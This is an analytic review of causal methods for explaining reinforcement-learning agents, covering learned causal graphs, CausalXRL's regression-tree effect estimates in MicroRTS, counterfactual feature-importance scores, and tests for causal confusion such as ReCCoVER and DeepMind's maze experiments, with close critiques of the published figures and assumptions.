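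In the StarCraft II task, the agent chooses what to build and gets a reward of 1 for each new marine, a basic soldier. The state has six features: workers, marines, barracks, supply depots, money and time. In one example, the agent decides to build supply depots, and the marked paths contain these changes.

| Steps after the decision | What changes |
|---|---|
| immediately | depots rise from 7 to 11, money falls from 505 to 330 |
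| 2 | barracks rise from 1 to 3, money rises to 465 |
| 3 | barracks rise from 3 to 6, money falls to 430 |
| 4 | marines rise from 0 to 6, for a reward of 6 |

The short explanation drawn from this chain is that the depots would eventually raise the number of marines from 0 to 6. Yu and colleagues say that the agent built the depots to unlock barracks and supply the marines. The arrows match the game's rules, but the explanation is doubtful because one depot is enough to unlock barracks and the agent already had seven. With no marines yet, it probably also had room for six, unless its workers had used up the supply. The chain connects the depots to later events but doesn't show that those events wouldn't have happened without them.

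The contrastive version comes closer to showing whether an action caused an outcome. The program replaces the action with another, simulates the following steps again and reports what differs. If six marines appear even when the agent builds nothing at first, the depots don't explain them. Replacing the action also changes what the policy does later, an effect the marked paths leave out because they contain no arrows from features to later actions. For example, the agent might build barracks because it sees more depots, but the graph would show only the environment's part of that connection.

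In a game with random events, simulating the future under each action still compares two typical matches. A counterfactual about a particular match has to keep that match's random events the same. *Look Back* (2026) proposes a "counterfactual world model" that takes the actual outcome as an extra input and predicts how a different action would have changed it. The outcome may only partly reveal the noise behind it, so the prediction can still be a probability distribution. The paper shows that such a model can be easier to learn than an ordinary world model when the environment is more complex than the actions.

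### How well the tests recover the arrows

Nobody knows the complete causal graph of StarCraft II, so Yu and colleagues built a small artificial environment with five features and four actions. Its equations make features rise together without affecting each other. Independence tests followed by attention identified the dependencies with 99.3% accuracy, compared with 97.0% for separate tests on each action's data and 90.0% for attention alone. If the score counts every possible arrow equally, there are 100 of them (five inputs, five outputs, four actions), and the published equations contain 26. A program that found no arrows would then score 74%, so 90% is a weaker result than it seems. The 99.3% is impressive, especially because the samples were dependent, and most independence tests are not designed for dependent samples. But an environment with five features and known equations is much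 easier than a real task.

In the larger environments, the learned graph can miss causal links when the agent explores too little. The StarCraft II graph has no arrow from workers to money, although workers collect minerals. Yu and colleagues attribute the missing arrow to the agent rarely trying to build more workers.

In the lander's graph, the outcome "resting on the ground" has no parents. The team again attributes this to too few opportunities to observe it, but also concludes that resting is not an important consideration for the agent. That conclusion doesn't follow, because a lander can aim to come to rest throughout a flight but do so only once, at the end, which leaves very little data on what causes it. A missing arrow in a learned graph can mean either that there is no effect or that there was too little data to detect one.

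Testing is also slow. Zhang and colleagues give the worst-case complexity of a search like PC as O(n^(k+2)) for n variables with at most k neighbours each, compared with O(n²) for their treatment-effect method. The rule of Yu and colleagues also needs only about n² tests, but each one takes a lot of computation.

### Masks learned together with the dynamics

Another approach trains one network to predict the next state and learns a mask that hides some of its inputs. Cao, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Empowerment Gain through Causal Structure Learning in Model-Based RL*, write the dynamics of feature i as

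s'_i = f(M_s ⊙ s, M_a ⊙ a, ε_i),

where ⊙ multiplies entry by entry and the masks for output i contain only zeros and ones. A zero removes an input, which is the same as deleting its arrow.

Their program first trains the network on all inputs. It then learns the mask either by running independence tests, much as Yu and colleagues do, or by subtracting a penalty λ from the training objective for every 1 in the mask. With the penalty, the program keeps an arrow only if it improves the predictions by more than λ. Unlike the attention weights, the mask is the same for every action.

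The penalty makes an arrow's survival depend on where the agent has been. Suppose the cart's velocity carries noise with standard deviation 0.1, and let d be the standard deviation of the part of its position that its velocity and push do not already reveal. For normally distributed data, adding position as an input raises the average log-likelihood by

½ ln(1 + (0.2d / 0.1)²) = ½ ln(1 + 4d²).

The gain is about 0.80 when the cart roams widely (d = 1), but only about 0.005 when a skilled agent keeps it near the summit (d = 0.05). A penalty of 0.01 would therefore keep the arrow in the first case and delete it in the second, even though the hill is the same in both cases.

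Cao and colleagues address this with better exploration. They train an exploration policy to seek "empowerment", a measure of how strongly the agent's actions determine the next state, and to favour states where empowerment is higher under the masked model than under the unmasked one. They then use the new transitions to update the mask. Later, while learning its task, the agent gets a bonus for visiting states that the unmasked model predicts better than the masked one, where the mask may have removed a real cause.

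Cao and colleagues report that their method produces more accurate graphs than other causal methods across six environments. They also report faster learning, which is their main goal. The exploration probably helps most with arrows that start at actions, because the agent still cannot randomise features such as humidity.

### Reading causes from derivatives

Some recent work skips the search for a graph and calls a learned transition function an SCM. Bareinboim and Zhang (2026) provide some basis for this in *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning*, where they argue that every standard reinforcement learning environment implicitly encodes an SCM. But a network fitted to an environment's transitions may predict them well without recovering the equations behind them.

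da Costa Cunha and colleagues include a method of this kind, ExplainableSCM, in their survey. They train a network f(s, a) to predict the next state while the agent learns, and measure the importance of feature i by the average size of the derivative,

I_i = E[ |∂f(s, a) / ∂s_i| ].

They tested it on CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, and on the lunar lander. Pole angle was the most important feature in CartPole. In the lander, horizontal position ranked first, followed by vertical velocity. The predicted next states correlated with the real ones at 0.9997 and 0.994.

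A model can predict accurately even if its derivatives are not causal effects. The four models that fit the cart's log equally well have derivatives with respect to position that range from -0.4 to 0.5, and only one of these derivatives is the effect of the hill. A hidden common cause, such as unrecorded cloud, can also distort a derivative. A network can also have nearly the right values but the wrong slope. For example, adding 0.001 sin(1000p) to a correct equation changes its predictions by at most 0.001 but its derivative by as much as 1.

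These dangers may be small in CartPole, where the agent observes everything that matters and explores with random actions, so the derivatives are probably close to the physical ones. But they measure how a feature affects the next step with the action held fixed, which explains little about why the agent acts as it does.

The lander's result illustrates this. da Costa Cunha and colleagues say horizontal position ranked first because the lander has to land in the right place. But that need comes from the reward, and the network predicts only the next state. In flight, gravity and the engines work the same way wherever the lander is, so horizontal position affects little except the next horizontal position. It may score high mostly because a spacecraft stays near where it was a moment ago. An agent that ignored its horizontal position would fly under the same physics, so the variables could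 be ranked the same way for it.

The survey also cites stability as evidence. Across similar states, the importance scores had a variance of 0.003 in CartPole and 0.023 in the lander, compared with 0.076 and 0.074 for random attribution, an average reduction of 82%. The survey describes this baseline as giving every feature uniform importance, but uniform scores would never change, so their variance would be zero. The reported variances are closer to 0.083, the variance of numbers drawn at random between 0 and 1. Almost any fixed procedure would be more stable than that, including a wrong one. For example, three of the four cart models are wrong, but all four are perfectly stable because their derivatives are constant.

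Islam, Barua and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Agent Interactions through their Causal Behavior and Counterfactuals*, learn a structural causal model (SCM) of the dynamics and reward in mobile-env, a simulator of a mobile phone network. They use it to trace causal chains, make interventions and answer counterfactual questions about why an action leads to higher reward. They report that the SCM closely approximates the simulator's transitions, which is evidence about how well it predicts. An intervention in the SCM also gives only a prediction, but a researcher can test it by making the same change in mobile-env and checking whether the simulated network responds as predicted.

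## Estimating the effect of each state feature on every other

An independence test can show that one feature depends on another, but not how strongly. CausalXRL, a method from Zhang and colleagues, estimates the strength directly. It takes each feature in turn as the treatment, or possible cause, and every other feature as an outcome. For each pair, it estimates the conditional average treatment effect (CATE), which is the average effect across cases with the same values of the other features. It draws an arrow from the treatment to the outcome when this estimate is clearly above or below zero.

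The paper's main example is MicroRTS, a small two-player strategy game built for research and played on a 16 × 16 grid. Workers collect resources and build barracks, which produce three kinds of fighter. Light and Heavy units have four hit points each and strike adjacent squares for 2 and 4 points of damage respectively. A Ranged unit has one hit point and does 1 point of damage from up to three squares away. The agent plays blue, and COAC, the program that won the 2020 MicroRTS competition, plays red.

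### From game states to changes in unit counts

The raw state has 6,912 numbers, 27 for each of the 256 squares. Experts therefore choose a short list of features that people can follow, here the number of units of each type on each side. For harder cases, Zhang and colleagues propose that several experts nominate features independently, debate them using the same replays and then vote. Unlike in Madumal's method, the experts choose only the variables, and the causal arrows between them are inferred from data.

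The program replays episodes of the trained agent and stores the feature values whenever they differ from the last stored ones. It then computes how much each feature changes from one record to the next, and standardises the current values by subtracting each feature's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. For treatment j and outcome i, it fits

Δx_i = f(x_j, x_rest) + ε,

where Δx_i is the change in feature i by the next record, and x_rest contains every feature except i and j. The estimated effect is

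τ = f(1, x_rest) - f(0, x_rest).

The fitting method produces many plausible versions of f, each of which gives a value of τ. If the central 95% of these values lies on one side of zero, the program draws an arrow from j to i.

### Regression trees as estimators of effects

For f, the team uses Bayesian additive regression trees (BART), which Chipman, George and McCulloch (2008) introduced for prediction. A regression tree sorts cases by yes-or-no tests and assigns one number to all cases that reach the same leaf. For example, a tree might assign 0 to states without a blue barracks, 0.02 to states with a barracks and few workers, and 0.05 to states with a barracks and many workers. To make a prediction, BART adds the outputs of many small trees, 200 by default. Its prior, the probabilities it assigns before using any data, puts 83% on trees with two or three leaves and pulls the leaf values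 toward zero, so each tree contributes only a little.

The fitting program updates the trees one at a time. For each tree, it subtracts the other trees' predictions from the data, proposes a small change, such as splitting a leaf, and accepts or rejects the change at random, with better-fitting changes more likely to be accepted. Then it redraws the leaf values. The program discards the early passes, and each later pass through the trees yields one complete forest. A single run produces about 1,000 forests, according to *Very Fast Bayesian Additive Regression Trees on GPU* (Petrillo, 2024).

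Each forest gives its own value of τ for a given state. The method keeps the arrow if the middle 950 of 1,000 values run from 0.03 to 0.20, but removes it if they run from -0.01 to 0.20, because that range includes zero.

A regression can estimate a causal effect under two conditions, which Hahn, Murray and Carvalho (2017), in *Bayesian regression tree models for causal inference*, write for a yes-or-no treatment Z and covariates X:

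Y(0), Y(1) ⊥ Z | X and 0 < P(Z = 1 | X) < 1.

The first, ignorability, means that no confounder is missing from X. The second, overlap, is the positivity requirement applied to treatments. If both hold, f(1, x) - f(0, x) is the CATE, so the remaining task is to estimate f well. BART is a reasonable choice. Petrillo notes that a series of data challenges confirmed it as one of the best regression methods for causal inference.

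### The global graph and the local model

The global graph uses effect samples from all recorded states, and its arrows have no weights. For a local model, the program puts the features of one game state into the already fitted forests, applies the same 95% rule and labels each remaining arrow with its average effect. The set of arrows can therefore differ between states.

The global rule misses effects that change sign. If extra workers speed up barracks construction early in the match and slow it down later, the samples fall on both sides of zero and no arrow appears. As a more flexible alternative, Zhang and colleagues suggest clustering the states by their features and estimated effects, and keeping an arrow if any cluster has a consistent effect. This could recover real arrows but could also create false ones, because clustering that uses the estimates will split random values around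 zero into a positive cluster and a negative one.

The team calls the 95% rule conservative. When they widened the interval from 90% to 95% in one example, the global graph lost five arrows, three of which follow from the rules of the game: blue bases to blue workers, red workers to red barracks, and red barracks to red Heavies. A player usually has one base, so the records probably contain few examples of any other number, which may explain the loss of the first of these arrows. The absence of an arrow at 95% is therefore weak evidence that there is no effect.

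In a local model, false arrows are the bigger danger. With 14 features there are 182 ordered pairs, so if no feature affected any other and each test had a 5% error rate, about nine arrows would still appear. The intervals may also be too narrow. Petrillo warns that the sampler does not converge in most problems, and cites an example where 90% intervals contained the true value 54% of the time. Chipman and colleagues were more optimistic because they found that repeated runs gave very similar results. BART also treats the errors in different records as independent, which is doubtful for successive moments of one match.

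### From barracks to enemy Heavies

In the state that Zhang and colleagues work through, a blue worker is building a barracks, while red already has one and is producing a Heavy. The local model includes these arrows:

| From | To | Sign |
|---|---|---|
| blue barracks | blue Ranged | + |
| blue Ranged | red Heavy | - |
| blue Heavy | red Heavy | - |
| blue Ranged | blue Heavy | - |
| blue Heavy | blue Ranged | - |

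The first two arrows form a chain in which more barracks lead to more Ranged units, which lead to fewer enemy Heavies. The last two form a loop, which is not allowed in most causal graphs. This loop causes no contradiction because each arrow runs from one feature's current value to a later change in another. The team interprets the loop as a trade-off in production, which fits the rules because both units cost two resources and come from the same building.

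The paper adds that the arrow from blue Ranged units is slightly stronger, at -0.88 compared with -0.55, and concludes that the chain through Ranged units is a promising way to weaken red. This seems to compare the two arrows of the loop. If so, the numbers measure which unit type crowds out the other more, which is weak evidence about which kills more Heavies. The scale of the weights is also unclear. The algorithm as printed standardises the inputs but not the outcome, so -0.88 would mean losing most of a Heavy at every recorded step, which is hard to believe for armies of a few units.

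In the match, a Ranged unit from the new barracks later killed a red Heavy. The team also simulated producing more blue Heavies, and one of them also killed a red Heavy. Both kills agree with the signs of the arrows, but the rules allow such kills whatever the graph looks like. A better test would restart the match many times from the same state, with and without the extra unit, and compare the average number of red Heavies some steps later.

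These arrows reflect both the environment and the two players' policies. A barracks produces nothing until a player orders it to, and the graph has no variable for the order. The arrow from blue barracks to blue Ranged therefore exists partly because this agent often trains Ranged units. Under the same rules, an agent that used its barracks only for Light units would have no such arrow. The graph is thus informative about the agent's strategy, as intended, but its arrows could also change if another program played red.

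### Why game time is a covariate

Unit counts in MicroRTS, like those in StarCraft II, rise together as a match goes on. Zhang and colleagues add the number of elapsed game steps to the covariates so that the regression compares states from similar stages. They leave time out of the local graphs they show to users, because an arrow from time to the number of Heavies would make time look like a cause.

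Controlling for time removes only the confounding due to how long the match has run. At step 500, one match may be nearly won while another has barely begun. A player with more resources at that step will tend to have more barracks and also to add more soldiers, so the regression will overestimate the effect of barracks on soldiers unless it includes resources.

### What it costs

CausalXRL fits one model for each ordered pair of features, which makes n² = 196 models for n = 14 features. With at most k = 3 neighbours per feature, the worst-case number of independence tests is much larger, at n^(k+2), or about 538,000. Zhang and colleagues measured the running times of PC, FCI and CausalXRL, averaged over five runs, and found that they differ by much less than these counts do.

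| Environment | Features | PC | FCI | CausalXRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 4 | 1.7 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| LunarLander | 8 | 12.6 | 5.1 | 0.3 |
| PongDuel (two-player Pong) | 12 | 23.2 | 8.7 | 0.5 |
| MicroRTS-Lite | 14 | 20.9 | 7.4 | 0.5 |

With 14 features, CausalXRL was about 42 times as fast as PC and 15 times as fast as FCI. The gap is probably due to the software as well as the algorithms, since FCI was faster than PC throughout even though it needs extra tests. The table omits the n² rule of Yu and colleagues.

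The 0.5 seconds is surprisingly short. A run of 1,000 draws with 200 trees makes 200,000 tree updates, so 182 runs would make about 36 million. Unless many processors shared the work, the team must have used far fewer trees or draws, or timed only part of the process. With few draws, the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles used to decide each arrow are rough estimates. Running time also depends on the amount of data. Chipman and colleagues found that the time for a default BART run grew roughly with the square of the number of cases, but hardly at all with the number of features.

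### Whether the listed features include every confounder

Zhang and colleagues assume ignorability on the grounds that the list includes all relevant state variables. This is plausible for CartPole, where the list is the whole state. In MicroRTS, the list replaces 6,912 numbers with a few unit counts, which leaves out where the units are and how much health they have. Suppose blue controls the middle of the map, so that its Ranged units survive longer and are more numerous, and red's Heavies die sooner because they must cross open ground. The regression would attribute some of those deaths to the number of Ranged units.

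Counts are also vague treatments. "One more Ranged unit" could mean a unit beside the enemy base or one stuck in a corner, and the effect depends on which. But Hahn and colleagues explicitly assume that a treatment has only one version.

Even a complete list would not remove all the bias, because BART's prior favors simple functions, which can introduce some. Suppose an agent trains Ranged units when a complicated combination of features indicates that red's Heavies are about to be destroyed. Representing that combination takes many splits on many features. A single split on the number of Ranged units captures most of the same pattern, and the prior makes it more probable. The estimated effect of the Ranged units then includes losses that would have happened anyway.

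Hahn and colleagues call this regularisation-induced confounding. They expect it to be worst when whoever assigns the treatment bases it on the predicted outcome, like the doctor who treats severe cases aggressively. A trained agent may well act this way too, since training rewards it for responding to what is likely to happen next. As a remedy, they estimate the probability of treatment from the covariates and give that estimate to the outcome model as another input. They also use separate forests for the treatment effect and for everything else.

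*CausalXRL* mentions a model of treatment assignment, but neither of its printed algorithms uses one. *The How and Why of Bayesian Nonparametric Causal Inference* (2021) argues that it is usually necessary to model both the assignment and the outcome. For part of the repair, *StochTree* (2025) describes an R and Python package that includes the model of Hahn and colleagues. Their version is for yes-or-no treatments, so it would need some adaptation to handle unit counts.

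### What a move from 0 to 1 means

By default, CausalXRL compares a feature's average with the value one standard deviation above it, which are 0 and 1 on a standardised scale. This comparison makes sense for a continuous feature such as speed, as long as both values occur alongside the same values of the other features. For a small count, it may not correspond to anything in the game.

Suppose blue has one barracks in 60% of the records and none in the rest. The mean is 0.6 and the standard deviation is 0.49, so the program compares 0.6 barracks with 1.09. One common BART setting places splits midway between observed values, which here allows only one split, at 0.5. Both 0.6 and 1.09 are above 0.5, so every tree gives them the same prediction. The estimated effect is then exactly zero in every draw, and the graph cannot have an arrow from barracks to any other feature, even if the true effect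 is large.

If blue has the barracks in 40% of the records instead, the comparison is between 0.4 and 0.89, which fall on opposite sides of the split, so the estimate is the full effect of having a barracks. The other common setting spaces up to 100 splits evenly over the range. The estimate is then a fraction of the full effect, on average about 40% in the first case and 49% in the second, because only some of the possible splits fall between the two values.

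The trees also don't need the standardisation. Zhang and colleagues say it improves convergence, but Chipman and colleagues point out that BART's predictors need no rescaling, since a split between zero and one barracks sorts the records the same way on any scale. A simple fix would be to compare real counts, such as the current number of barracks and one more, which the published algorithm allows. This would also suit the local model better, because its estimated effects currently depend on the state's other features but not on the treatment's own current value. A player with no Ranged units and a player with five get the same estimate if everything else is equal.

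Overlap remains a problem whichever pair of values is compared. If the agent always trains its first Ranged unit at the same point in the same build-up, the records contain no comparable states without one. BART still returns an estimate, based on whatever data falls in the same leaves. Its intervals tend to widen far from the data, which helps, but a wide interval only removes the arrow, so the user can't see that the comparison was missing.

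### The outcome's own current level

The regression for the change in feature i excludes the current value of feature i. This is clear from both the printed algorithm and the conference slides, in which Zhang and colleagues describe the covariates as the features left over after choosing a treatment and an outcome. The exclusion is probably the most serious flaw in the method, because how much a count changes usually depends on how large it already is (an army of ten can lose more soldiers than an army of one).

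Suppose blue's Heavies change by

ΔH = 0.3 - 0.2H

per step, from steady production and the loss of a fifth of them. Ranged units, R, have no effect on H. But suppose both counts average 1.5, have the same spread and correlate at 0.8, because both are high when blue is doing well. Then the expected number of Heavies given R is 0.3 + 0.8R, and a regression that leaves out H finds

E[ΔH | R] = 0.3 - 0.2(0.3 + 0.8R) = 0.24 - 0.16R.

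Each Ranged unit seems to reduce blue's Heavies by 0.16 per step. If Ranged units follow the same kind of equation, each Heavy seems to reduce them by the same amount. The graph then has negative arrows in both directions, as in the MicroRTS example, although no trade-off exists here. The other covariates would weaken the correlation between R and H and could reverse it, in which case a real trade-off might disappear from the graph. Including H in the regression would make the coefficient on R zero, as it should be.

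Medical statisticians know of the same mistake in studies that analyse how much a patient has changed since the first visit. In *Analyses of 'change scores' do not estimate causal effects in observational data*, Tennant, Arnold and colleagues (2019) simulated the effect of waist size on later insulin levels, with a true total effect of 0.200. When starting insulin also affected waist size, regressing the change in insulin on waist size gave 0.119, while adding starting insulin to the regression recovered 0.200. When waist size affected starting insulin instead, the regression on changes gave -0.031, which has the wrong sign.

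Taking differences does no harm by itself. In a linear model, y' - y = a + bx + cy is the same equation as y' = a + bx + (1 + c)y, with the same effect b. The harm comes from omitting y, which CausalXRL could fix by adding y as a covariate to each fit.

A related problem comes from storing a record only when some feature has changed. Suppose a new worker appears with probability 0.1 at each game step, and any barracks blue has independently produces a Light unit with probability 0.1. Without a barracks, every stored change is a new worker, so the average is 1 new worker per record. With a barracks, a record is stored with probability 0.19 at each step, and the average falls to 0.1 / 0.19 = 0.53. The barracks seems to halve the growth in workers, although workers appear just as often as before. Measuring changes over a fixed number of game steps would avoid this.

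### Surrogates of behavior

Zhang and colleagues describe their graphs as "human-interpretable causal surrogates of the trained policy's behavior". They intend the graphs to match what the policy does over the recorded episodes, not to recover its internal reasoning or neural computation. As evidence, they report that models built from the graphs predicted 86% to 91% of the agents' actions in four environments, and that eight experienced strategy players generally rated the explanations well.

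Zhang and colleagues go further in the lay summary on the conference's website, saying that the graphs reveal "the reasons behind specific decisions". The method uses only unit counts and other recorded features, so it would miss any reasons that lie in the network.

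## Changing input features to see what drives the agent's actions

An analyst who has the trained policy can do more than fit models to recorded play. They can change one feature of the state, run the policy and see whether it picks a different action. One run that starts next to the door without the key, for instance, shows whether an agent relies on its location alone. (*Learning Nonlinear Causal Reductions to Explain Reinforcement Learning Policies* perturbs the agent's actions instead, to explain its return.)

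When changing one feature affects others, the analyst also has to choose whether to hold the others fixed, which gives the direct effect on the action, or let them change, which gives the total effect.

### Scoring a feature by its total effect

Wang and colleagues measure total effects. The analyst supplies the graph's environment arrows, both within a step and from one step to the next, from background knowledge or a search such as PC. The method assumes a policy arrow from every state feature to the action. A program then fits one equation per variable to recorded play, in the form

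V_i = f_i(PA_i) + U_i.

To score feature i for one decision, the program subtracts each prediction from the observed value to get the noise, then calculates the counterfactual action after raising the feature by a small amount δ. The score is

w_i = |A(s_i + δ) - a| / δ,

where a is the actual action and A(s_i + δ) the counterfactual one. The program also does this with a decrease and averages the two scores.

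The experiment therefore happens inside a fitted model, whose policy equation is a copy of the agent's policy learned from logs. If two features always move together in the logs, the copy can depend on the wrong one. This seems avoidable, because the method assumes the analyst has the real policy and could run it on the changed features.

Wang and colleagues compare their score with saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an input that matter most to a network. *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (2017) made such maps by blurring small regions of a game screen and measuring how much the policy's output changed. With a list of features, the equivalent is to raise one feature and hold the rest fixed. Wang and colleagues call the resulting score "associational", which is misleading because changing a network's input and measuring its output is also an experiment, although it captures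 only the feature's direct effect.

Their smallest example shows how much this matters. With the constants they chose, the equations come to

S2 = 2·S1 + U2

A = S1 - 2·S2² + 3·S3 + U_A,

and the current state has S1 = 0.50 and S2 = 0.86, so U2 = -0.14. Raise S1 to 0.60 and hold S2 fixed, and the action rises by 0.10, for a score of 1. If S2 is allowed to follow, it becomes 2 × 0.60 - 0.14 = 1.06. The term -2·S2² then falls by 0.768, the action falls by 0.668 overall, and the score is 6.68. Lowering S1 by the same amount gives 5.08, so the average is 5.88.

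| Feature | Score with the others held fixed | Score when consequences follow |
|---|---|---|
| S1 | 1.00 | 5.88 |
| S2 | 3.44 | 3.44 |
| S3 | 3.00 | 3.00 |

S1 moves from last place to first because most of its influence passes through S2. The absolute value in the formula also hides a change of sign, because the direct effect of raising S1 is to increase the action, but the total effect is to decrease it.

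The method can also score variables that the agent doesn't observe. In the irrigation task, rain affects the decision only by making the air more humid. In the equations in the paper's appendix, a unit of rain raises humidity by 0.7, and in the state that Wang and colleagues examine, a unit of humidity lowers irrigation by about 0.60. Rain's total effect is therefore about -0.42, but a saliency map has no entry for rain. The path from humidity through crop weight, which the paper uses to motivate the method, is weak. Under the same equations, its effect is less than 0.03 in either direction if the previous day's irrigation was between 0 and 1.

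### One distance measured from two ends

In another of the paper's tests, a car must reach the end of a road as quickly as possible and stop there. Its state contains its velocity, its distance from the start (X), and its distance to the end (D). The best policy depends on D but not X: the car accelerates fully until D equals the braking distance, then brakes fully. (The paper's formula for this policy has the inequality reversed.)

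Changing X has no effect when D is held fixed, so a saliency map gives X a score of zero throughout. Wang and colleagues' graph has an arrow from X to D, so when they change X, D changes too, and X gets a peak score of 0.502, the same as D.

Both scores are above zero only around steps 303 to 322, when the car is close to the point where it starts to brake. At other steps, a small change in distance doesn't alter the action. A larger δ widens this window and lowers the peak. A score of zero at step 100 therefore doesn't mean that the agent doesn't use distance.

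Wang and colleagues defend X's score by arguing that the distance travelled (X) physically causes the distance remaining (D). But D is the length of the road minus X, so one could equally draw the arrow from D to X, which would give X a score of zero. Because of this choice, the previous step's X peaks at 0.502 in the published scores while the previous step's D scores zero, even though either number determines the other.

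### Importance over time

To score earlier steps, the program links one copy of the graph per step, with the same equations in each copy. A change to an early feature or action then carries through to the current decision.

Wang and colleagues test this on Blackjack, where the player either draws a card or stops. The noise in the equation for the player's hand represents which cards are drawn, so a counterfactual keeps the same cards. Raising the hand by one point at the first step usually leaves it one point higher at the fourth, and early hands matter about as much to the decision as late ones. Past actions matter more the closer they are to the decision.

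In the lunar lander, total and direct scores differ only for the lander's position and angle, which also affect whether its legs touch the ground. While the lander is slowing its descent, the previous step's angle generally scores higher than the current angle, presumably because an earlier tilt has had time to affect other features.

Blackjack also shows that the basic score can miss important features. One extra point rarely changes the choice between drawing and stopping, so the player's hand scores zero at most steps, even though it is central to the decision. Wang and colleagues therefore offer a second score, which replaces the action in the formula with its Q-value, the return the agent expects after taking it. This score can overrate features that affect the reward but not the choice of action. Suppose the reward is 100·S2 + a·S1, where the action a is between -1 and 1. The best action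 depends only on the sign of S1, but S2 gets the higher Q-value score because it changes the reward more. Wang and colleagues recommend the second score only as a supplement. For policies that output probabilities, measuring the change in those probabilities would probably avoid both problems.

### Causal confusion

Total effects can't show whether an agent uses the wrong feature. A car that brakes according to X and one that brakes according to D would get the same total-effect score for X. To tell them apart, the analyst has to vary one feature without letting the other change with it.

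Causal confusion means relying on a feature that merely accompanied the right cue in training. The term comes from imitation learning, in which a program learns to copy an expert. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2019) describes a driving model whose input includes a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. The model learns to brake only when the light is on. This matches the training data well, but the light comes on only after braking starts, so the model will not start to brake. It therefore drives worse than a model without the light in its input, even though it has more information.

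*Feedback in Imitation Learning* (2021) argues that people often confuse this problem with covariate shift, in which a copied policy drifts into situations unlike the expert's. The paper accepts that a hidden confounder would cause failures even with unlimited data. Whichever explanation is right, the test is to switch the light on and off and see whether the car brakes, so the dispute matters mainly for training a better driver.

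Agents trained by reward can learn to rely on a feature that merely correlates with the one that matters. In the Atari game Pong, the built-in opponent moves its paddle up and down to follow the ball, so paddle and ball are usually at similar heights. *HackAtari* (2024) reports agents that follow the opponent's paddle instead of the ball. Importance maps of these agents highlight the ball and both paddles, so the agents appear to understand the game. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025) exposes this reliance on the opponent's paddle by freezing the opponent whenever the ball is moving toward the agent.

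The problem also affects language models trained with reinforcement learning to use tools. In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 500 factual questions, which web search helps to answer, and 500 maths problems, for which a Python interpreter is more useful. In one run, they put a label resembling a web-index reference before every factual question. They then tested the model on maths problems with and without the label. On one set of school-level problems, it searched the web 40.1% of the time with the label and 0.9% without it, a difference of 39.2 percentage points. For a model trained without the label, the difference was 1.4 points.

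This is an unusually clean intervention, because adding the label leaves the maths problem unchanged. Accuracy was 83.0% with the label and 84.4% without, so someone who checked only the answers would hardly have noticed the change in behaviour. Putting labels that suggested programming on the maths problems in training did not cause a similar rise in Python use on factual questions. The model's maths scores barely improved during training, so Yang and colleagues suggest that a shortcut forms only for a tool the model has learned to use well. They removed the search habit with a penalty of 0.5 for each tool call that a second language model judged unnecessary.

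### How ReCCoVER looks for it

Yang and colleagues knew which cue to test because they had planted it, whereas ReCCoVER, Gajcin and Dusparic's method, tests many features in turn. It first collects critical states, where the expected return is higher than in any state one action away. These tend to come just before a reward. In each critical state, it sets one feature to other values and leaves the rest unchanged. It keeps only the changed states that the agent visited at most once in recorded play, which are those with a novelty above 0.9, where novelty is 1/√n for a state that occurred n times.

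The program then runs the agent for a few steps from each changed state. A poor result could mean either that the agent relies on the wrong feature or that the change made the task impossible, for example by moving the goal out of reach. To distinguish the two, Gajcin and Dusparic train another network that learns a separate policy for each of several subsets of the features. If one of these policies does much better than the agent from the same state, the task was possible, and the program reports causal confusion.

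ReCCoVER was tested on two small grid worlds. In the first, a taxi picks up a passenger and drives to a destination. The state includes a description of the passenger that usually reveals the destination. The destination was scrambled during training so that the agent had to rely on the description. ReCCoVER found 16 critical states, created about nine changed versions of each, and flagged four of the 16. In all four, the taxi was about to drop off its passenger, and changing the destination without changing the description made the agent fail. It flagged no pick-ups, where the destination doesn't matter yet.

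In the second world, the agent drives behind another car toward a traffic light. It was trained to copy the car and ignore the light. ReCCoVER flagged one of two critical states, in which the light is red and the car ahead drives on. But the agent can't ignore the other car everywhere, because it needs to avoid hitting it. After both agents were retrained to use different features in different situations, ReCCoVER flagged nothing, though it found only one critical state to check for the retrained driver.

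These results show that the method can find confusion that its designers introduced. The designers tried only four of the 32 possible feature subsets for the taxi and three of the 64 for the traffic world, and each selection included one that solved the problem. The number of possible subsets doubles with every added feature. People also had to check the critical states and work out by hand where the agent should use other features. *Better Decisions through the Right Causal World Model* (2025) called automatic detection and correction of the correlations behind such confusion underexplored.

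### Behavioural experiments at DeepMind

*Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety* (Déletang, Grau-Moya and colleagues, 2020), a technical report from DeepMind, treats the agent as a black box and leaves the choice of hypotheses to a human analyst. The analyst first explores the agent's behavior in a simulator. All the simulator's randomness comes from a known seed, so the analyst can rewind a run, change something and let it continue. The analyst then writes down a causal model with a few variables, estimates its probabilities from many simulated runs and uses it to answer questions about interventions and counterfactuals. Where possible, the analyst checks the answers in the simulator.

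The first experiment uses a T-shaped maze with a reward at the end of one arm. The floor is either grass or sand. Agent A trained only in mazes where the floor type indicated which side the reward was on, and agent B trained on all four combinations of floor and side. In the mazes from A's training, both agents almost always found the reward, so watching them there could not distinguish the two. The analysts then moved the reward to a random side regardless of the floor, and separately changed the floor regardless of the reward. The table gives probabilities estimated from 1,000 runs.

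| Question | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Goes left when it finds the reward on the left | 0.996 | 0.996 |
| Goes right when it finds the reward on the right | 0.987 | 0.996 |
| Goes left under do(reward = left) | 0.536 | 0.996 |
| Goes right under do(reward = right) | 0.473 | 0.996 |
| Goes left under do(floor = grass) | 0.996 | 0.515 |
| Goes right under do(floor = sand) | 0.987 | 0.497 |

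Agent A follows the floor and agent B follows the reward. (The text pairs sand with left in A's training but the results pair grass with left, so one of them must have the labels swapped.) The third row comes from averaging over floors:

P(left | do(reward = left)) = Σ_f P(left | floor = f, reward = left) P(floor = f).

If A goes left 99.6% of the time on grass and 1.3% of the time on sand, and each floor is equally likely, its overall probability of going left is about 0.50, close to the reported 0.536. The 0.996 that recurs in the table probably represents an outcome that occurred every time. The analysts started from a flat prior, so 250 successes in 250 runs give an estimate of 251/252 = 0.996, and 250 is a quarter of the total.

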